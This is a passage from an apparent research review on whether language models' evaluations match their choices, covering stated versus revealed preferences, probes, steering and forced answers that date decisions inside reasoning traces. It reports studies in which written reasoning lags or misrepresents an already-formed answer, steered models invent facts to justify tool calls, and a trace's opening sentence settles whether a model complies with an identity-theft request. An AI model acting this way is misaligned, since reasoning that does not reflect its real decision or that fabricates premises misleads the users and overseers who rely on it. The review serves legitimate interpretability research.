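| Taxi | 1 | 0.20 |
| Van | 1 | 0.05 |
| Post | 0 | 0 |

The model fully accepts the van as an answer but rarely generates it. This is consistent under the paper's definition, which requires the generator to give some probability to every answer the validator accepts and none to any other. The validator's column resembles a set of approved actions, and the generator's resembles the choice of one. The model would be inconsistent if it generated the post as an answer and then rejected it.

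The most direct way to get a language model to approve several options is to ask it about each one. But each answer comes from a separate run, so the model may accept the van when asked about it without having considered the van when it named the courier.

### Stated and revealed preferences

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which they show by choosing. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the distinction to language models. A model's stated preferences are the principles it endorses when asked general questions, and its revealed preferences are its decisions in detailed scenarios. For example, a model might rank honesty above kindness when asked a general question, then recommend a white lie to a particular user.

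The measured gap depends partly on which answers the researchers allow. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that most studies force models to choose one of two options, so a weak preference, indifference and uncertainty all look the same. When models could give a neutral answer to the general questions, their remaining stated preferences matched their forced choices in scenarios much better. When they could also give a neutral answer in the scenarios, many models consistently answered "depends" or "equal preference", and the correlation between their stated preferences and their scenario choices fell to around zero or below.

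A model with no preference between two options may pick a different one when the wording changes. If a test comparing the model's evaluations with its actions doesn't allow a neutral answer, the researcher will record this as a contradiction between what the model says and what it does.

A decision in a written scenario is also only a statement if it has no consequences. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) addressed this by having 20 models from ten companies carry out the tasks they chose. The models had similar preferences over questions and occupational tasks. Choices the models must carry out are better evidence of what they select, but like any choices, they don't show which of the other tasks the models would have accepted.

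### Two prompts or two stages

Most of these comparisons use one prompt to get an evaluation and another to get an action, so a mismatch may arise because the prompts set different tasks. Answering "Is the cell to the right a wall?" requires checking one cell, while answering "Which way will you go?" requires planning a route. A model can be good at the first task and bad at the second, just as someone can spot a blunder in a chess game but fail to find a good move. A mismatch therefore does not show that the model evaluated an action correctly and chose against that evaluation within a single decision.

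Chance produces mismatches too. Suppose a model names the courier with probability 0.8 and the taxi with probability 0.2. If an experimenter asks it the same question twice, the answers will differ in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32 per cent of cases. Chance alone could therefore explain a study's finding of 32 per cent disagreement between "Which is best?" and "Which will you book?" To show a further difference, the study would also need to measure how often the answers to each question change when it is repeated.

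This objection applies least to the findings on harmfulness and refusal. Zhao and colleagues read both from the same run, at tokens close together, so the model can't have judged a wrongly refused request harmless under one prompt and harmful under another. Their steering test added a question, but it compared two steering interventions under the same wording. Chen and colleagues' continuous text also avoids the problem, but the objection does apply to the wall cases, the validator tests and most work on stated preferences.

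An experimenter could reduce the problem by saving an agent's state halfway through a decision and copying it. Some copies would be told to book a delivery immediately, and others would be asked whether the taxi, the courier and the van were each acceptable. Repeating both requests would measure the effect of chance. If raising the van's price above the £15 limit in the saved text made the second group reject the van while the first group still booked the courier, that would be one of the two changes the separation test requires.

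Even then, the question "Would the van do?" might cause the model to evaluate the van for the first time. To rule this out, the experimenter would have to find an approval signal for the van in the activations of a copy of the model that nobody had asked.

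## When a language model's choice is settled

Approval can help cause a selection only if it comes first, so the order test depends on when the selection happens. Suppose a reasoning model (a language model trained to write out its reasoning at length before it answers) writes that the taxi, the courier and the van would all work, and then books the courier. If it had settled on the courier before it wrote anything, the written list played no part in the choice. Some recent studies find that a model's choice can be predicted before its reasoning starts, while others find that the reasoning changes the choice.

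### Three ways to date a choice

One way to find when a model settles on a choice is to make it answer at many points in the trace. In the grid world with the key and the locked door, the model settled on its choice about halfway through, by this measure.

A probe can predict the eventual choice from earlier activations without interrupting the model. A common score for probes is the AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random case of one kind above a random case of the other, for example a run that ends in a tool call above one that doesn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

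Steering then tests whether changing those activations changes the choice.

| Method | What it can show | What else could explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | What the model would choose if it had to answer now | The interruption may have prompted the choice |
| Probe | The activations contain information that predicts the choice | The information may be about the request, and the network may not use it |
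| Steering | Changing the activations changes the choice | The push may affect the later reasoning, or the words of the answer itself |

### Predicting the choice before any reasoning

*Therefore I am. I Think* applies its tool-call probes to the activations of two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, using requests from two benchmarks. In When2Call, the right response may be to call a tool, answer directly, ask for missing information or say that the available tools can't help. The other, built from parts of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), mixes requests that a listed tool can handle with requests that none can.

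Just before the first word of reasoning, the best probes had an AUC above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.90 in the fourth. AUC measures how well the probes ranked the cases, not the share of decisions they got right. It dropped early in the trace, about 5 per cent of the way through, then rose to nearly 1 by the end. The probes' predictions before the reasoning matched their predictions at the end more than 80 per cent of the time. The decision could still have changed in a fair number of cases, especially since two predictions of a yes-or-no decision often match by chance.

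*Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, by Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, reports a similar result for questions with two possible answers. Its current version, *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, covers five models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, which follow instructions but have no special training in long reasoning. At the last token before the reasoning, the probes had an AUC of at least 0.98 on two tasks, spotting anachronisms and judging whether an action is socially acceptable. Their AUC was between 0.81 and 0.96 for judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and between 0.69 and 0.88 for logic puzzles.

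The logic puzzles, whose answers were hardest to predict, were also the task where written reasoning helped most. Gemma 2 9B solved 65.4 per cent of them without reasoning and 89.6 per cent with it, but reasoning made almost no difference to its judgements of social acceptability. The researchers also tried GPT-OSS 20B, which does have special training in reasoning. Its early activations predicted its answers much less well on every task except anachronisms, where the AUC again exceeded 0.9.

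### Pushing the choice

To steer the tool-calling models, the researchers used the average difference in activations between runs that called a tool and runs that did not. They added this difference to the models' activations to encourage a call and subtracted it to discourage one. The table shows how often the strongest steering changed the decision. Each figure is based on 100 new examples.

| Model | Benchmark | Discouraging a call | Encouraging a call |
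|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

The paper's abstract gives the range as 7 to 79 per cent, although the lowest figure at the strongest setting is 11 per cent. A push of similar size along an unrelated direction, taken from true-or-false questions, changed no decisions, so the effect on tool calls is specific to the original direction.

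It is less clear that the effect comes from a decision made before the reasoning. The researchers found the direction in activations from before the trace, but they kept pushing while the model wrote, so the experiment doesn't isolate the model's state before it began to write. With reasoning mode off, Qwen3-4B changed its decision less often, in 18 to 29 per cent of cases at the strongest setting. With reasoning on, the push may have altered the reasoning, which then altered the decision, or it may just have had more tokens to act on.

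The traces often contained arguments for the new decision. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B replied that it couldn't play music. With steering, its reasoning led it to set the volume to 100. Two other language models compared the steered traces with the originals and sorted the changes into six types. On When2Call, they agreed on the type for 58 cases in which Qwen3-4B switched to calling a tool. In 53 of these, the steered trace contained made-up facts, default values or user wishes that supported the call.

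Steering in the other direction, away from a tool call, produced more hesitation than invention. When asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, the model normally searched for one. Under steering, it generated doubts about whether the city's name needed a state after it, then asked the user for more details. For Qwen3-4B on When2Call, the judges agreed on 27 switches away from a tool call, 18 of which showed this kind of hesitation.

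Cox and his colleagues found that steering along the probe's direction changed answers more often than random pushes did. The earlier version's abstract reports a rate of over 50 per cent, while the current one reports only that steering often flips answers. The comparison with random pushes matters more than the percentage, because a model that can no longer reason and is guessing between two answers will also change about half of them. The difference between steering and random pushes was clearest in the two largest models, which random pushes affected least. In GPT-OSS 20B, steering did hardly better than random pushes, even on anachronisms, where the probe could predict the answer.

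When steering produced a wrong answer, the reasoning sometimes included a false premise that supported it, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases, the premises were true but the answer contradicted them. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then answered that this was implausible. This suggests that steering can change the answer without acting through the written reasoning.

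However, neat rationalisations were a minority. In a random sample of 200 steered answers, the judge model found 47 with false premises that supported the answer and 40 with true premises that didn't support it. Another 108 had false premises and an answer that didn't follow from them, which looks more like general confusion. The researchers also steered every token after the prompt, including those of the final answer, and they acknowledge that steering the final answer directly may explain part of the effect.

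### How often reasoning changes the answer

Forced answers avoid some of these problems because they do not alter the activations. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced an answer before the reasoning began and after each sentence of it. They report that Qwen3-4B's answer changed in only 32 per cent of cases, and that the model wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change, though the average covers very different tasks.

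| Task for Qwen3-4B | Answer never changed | Average number of changes |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing one tool from a list | 97.7% | 0.21 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 58.6% | 3.59 |
| Writing a search query | 53.5% | 0.85 |
| Questions with a numeric answer | 19.4% | 7.15 |

Many of the changes lasted only a sentence or two. When Datta and colleagues counted a new answer only after it had lasted for several sentences, the average for numeric questions fell from 7.15 changes to 1.64. The brief changes make little difference to someone who wants to save computing time, but they may matter to someone studying how the model chooses, because it could still have been weighing one answer against another.

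Tool choices were almost completely stable, but this doesn't show that models select actions early. The task required the model to name exactly one tool from a fixed list, and if one tool plainly suits the request, the model will name it whenever it is asked. Its answer would stay the same whether it had already chosen or chose afresh at each interruption.

An unchanging answer also does not show that the rest of the trace only explains that answer. A model might use the remaining reasoning to check the answer and find nothing wrong. Reasoning mattered more on the numeric questions, where Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell by about 60 percentage points when it had to answer without reasoning, compared with about 15 on multiple-choice questions. In a further test on problems from the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, only 16 per cent of the reasoning came after the last change of answer. On Humanity's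 Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, about half did, but only 5.2 per cent of the answers were right, so a model can evidently settle early on a wrong answer.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, combined probes and forced answers with a third measure. They gave another language model the trace so far and asked whether the text had revealed a final answer. If the activations predict the answer long before this second model can find it, the text doesn't show how far the first model has got. They call such reasoning "performative". Goodfire, the company behind the study, adds in a summary also titled *Reasoning Theater* that the word isn't meant to imply deception.

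The study tested DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS 120B on two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond asks graduate-level science questions that take several steps. On MMLU-Redux, the probes and forced answers were already accurate at the start of the trace, while the reader of the text needed much more of the trace to be accurate. On GPQA-Diamond, the accuracy of all three began near chance and improved gradually.

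Boppana and colleagues calculated how much faster or slower the probe's accuracy rose than the reader's. A difference near zero means that the answer becomes readable in the text about as fast as it does in the activations. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS 120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the contrast was smaller and some mismatch remained on hard questions. Difficulty also depends on the model. On the same recall questions, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 started near chance, and its answers became readable mainly in the second half of the trace.

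Two of DeepSeek-R1's traces show the difference. Asked what the term "New World Order" meant, the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe gave one option a probability above 90 per cent throughout. A reader of the trace would have thought the model was still considering the other three. In a question about Python, the probe at first gave the highest probability to the answer that would be right in Python 2. At step 38 the model identified the question as being about Python 3, and the text and the probe changed to a different answer at about the same time.

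Phrases such as "wait" do not reliably mark these changes of mind. The probe stayed at 90 per cent confidence or more throughout 215 of 522 recall traces from DeepSeek-R1. In those 215, 2.0 per cent of steps contained a reconsideration, a realisation or a backtrack, compared with 4.5 per cent in the others. The abstract's claim that such moments occur "almost exclusively" alongside large shifts in belief is therefore too strong. DeepSeek-R1 tended to reconsider after a shift in the probe's reading on the recall questions but not on the science questions, while in GPT-OSS 120B such moments tended to come before the shifts. This evidence does not establish whether the text causes the change of mind or describes it.

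### The same request with different reasoning

The best evidence that reasoning affects a choice comes from running the same request many times. A model's activations just before it starts to reason depend only on the prompt, so they are the same in every run, and a probe that reads them must make the same prediction each time. If some runs end in a refusal and others in a helpful answer, the prompt alone can't have settled the choice, and the difference must come from what the model wrote afterwards.

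In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) used this approach on four open reasoning models. They collected 1,946 harmful or borderline requests and generated five traces for each request, then five replies from each trace. An automatic judge scored every reply from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance).

Suppose one trace always leads to refusal and another always leads to compliance. The scores then have a standard deviation of 0 within each trace and 0.5 across both traces combined. The researchers found this type of gap in all four models, so fixing the trace made the outcome more predictable. In GPT-OSS-20B, the average standard deviation within a trace was 0.003, so the trace almost completely determined whether the model would refuse.

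For many requests, the model refused in every run. Those cases don't show when the model decided, because it may have decided before the trace began or reached the same conclusion in each trace. To find where the decision forms, Yamaguchi and colleagues chose 32 requests for each of two models where different traces led to different outcomes. They kept the first sentence of a trace, then the first two, and so on, and each time had the model generate ten new completions.

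With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1's traces, the outcome was often fixed after the first sentence of the trace. On a request for identity theft instructions, the average score over 15 runs was 0.00 when the trace opened by saying that someone was asking the model how to do this, and 0.98 when it opened with the model trying to "figure out how someone might" do it. Another model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.13 and 1.00 with the same two openings.

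In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome became predictable more gradually over the trace. This model's explicit training in reasoning about safety rules might explain the difference, but so might its size, since it is larger than the distilled model. The sample can't show how common either pattern is, because the researchers picked requests on which the trace mattered. It does show that a choice can be open when the reasoning begins. In the distilled model, an accident of wording may settle the choice, rather than deliberation.

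*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* tested the role of the trace differently, by replacing it. For each combination of model and task, the researchers took 50 questions the model had answered correctly. When they replaced the reasoning with three dots, the model changed at most 20 per cent of its answers in 18 of the 20 combinations. They then replaced the original reasoning with a subtly wrong version that implied the opposite answer.

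| Task | Answers changed with no reasoning | Answers changed with misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 2 to 14% | 52 to 78% |
| Social acceptability | 0 to 2% | 10 to 38% |
| Sports | 10 to 52% | 16 to 54% |
| Logic puzzles | 0 to 20% | 18 to 40% |

On anachronisms, the models could answer without any reasoning but usually changed their answers when given a misleading argument. The researchers describe the early answer as "held defeasibly", meaning that contrary reasoning can overturn it. The models would not normally have written the misleading text themselves, so the experiment shows that the answer could change but doesn't show that a model's own reasoning often changes it.

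### A settled choice, a leaning or a feature of the request

Suppose a probe predicts "courier" before an assistant starts to reason, and the assistant then books the courier. The assistant may have already settled on the courier by the time of the prediction. It may only have leaned that way, and would have switched if it had learned of a couriers' strike while reasoning. Or the probe may have detected that the budget was tight, which made the assistant likely to choose the courier once it reasoned.

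The tool-calling probes could have picked up a feature of the request. Some prompts in When2Call include no tools, and a probe that detected an empty list would correctly predict that the model wouldn't call one. Cox and his colleagues looked at which words their probe directions favoured and found general concepts, such as "impossible" for the anachronism task, rather than labels for the answers. They conclude that the probes found concepts that settle the answer in context. Finding such a concept is nearly the same as finding the answer when the question is whether something is possible, but it need not be when the model is choosing an action, because a model can judge a request harmless and still refuse it.

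Changing the rule would test whether a probe is responding to a feature of the request rather than to the choice. If the instructions told the assistant to book the most expensive option within the limits, the budget would stay the same but the choice should become the van, at £14. A probe that still read "courier" would be responding to the budget, while one that switched to "van" would be tracking either a settled choice or a leaning.

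A researcher could separate those two by pushing the activations towards "taxi" only at the last token before the reasoning. In half of the runs, the assistant would then write a new reasoning trace. In the other half, the researcher would supply its original trace, which argues for the courier, up to the point just before the booking.

| What the early signal is | Booking after a new trace | Booking after the original trace |
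|---|---|---|
| A settled choice | Taxi | Taxi |
| A leaning | Taxi more often than before | Usually the courier |
| A feature the model doesn't use | Courier | Courier |

A feature the model uses, such as the size of the budget, could produce the same results as a leaning, so the experiment also needs both the change of rule and a random push for comparison.

None of these studies ran this experiment. Both steering studies kept steering throughout the trace, although Cox and his colleagues suggest stopping before the final answer in future work. Until someone runs it, a leaning is the most plausible interpretation of most of the early signals. It explains why probes can predict so many choices, why misleading reasoning changed the models' answers on anachronisms, and why refusals could vary between runs of the same request. On easy recall questions, the leaning can be so strong that the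 reasoning almost never reverses it, so it is reasonable to call the choice settled.

### What the timing leaves open about approval

These experiments track a single eventual answer, so they measure when a model selects it, not whether the model approved of several options earlier. The tool-calling probes distinguished only "tool" from "no tool", which puts answering directly, asking for information and declining into one category. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* recorded one answer at each step. The probes in *Reasoning Theater* gave a probability for each of the four options, but these probabilities only compare the options with one another, as a policy's do. Multiple-choice questions also normally have one right answer, so a model has little reason to approve of two.

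A model can make its choice early and still pass the order test. While reading the request, it could mark the taxi, the courier and the van as acceptable and then settle on the courier, all before it writes a word. That internal approval would come early enough to affect the choice, although a list of acceptable options in the trace would come too late. A late selection leaves more time for approval to come first, but the model may spend that time switching between single options and never accept two at once.

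To look for approval, researchers would need tasks with several acceptable options, and labels for options that were acceptable but not selected, so that a probe could learn to recognise approval. They could then run the saved-state experiment after every sentence of the trace, with some copies of the assistant making the booking and others judging the options. If the copies judged the taxi, the courier and the van all acceptable before the booking settled on the courier, the researchers could remove the assistant's approval of the courier at that point and see whether the booking changed.
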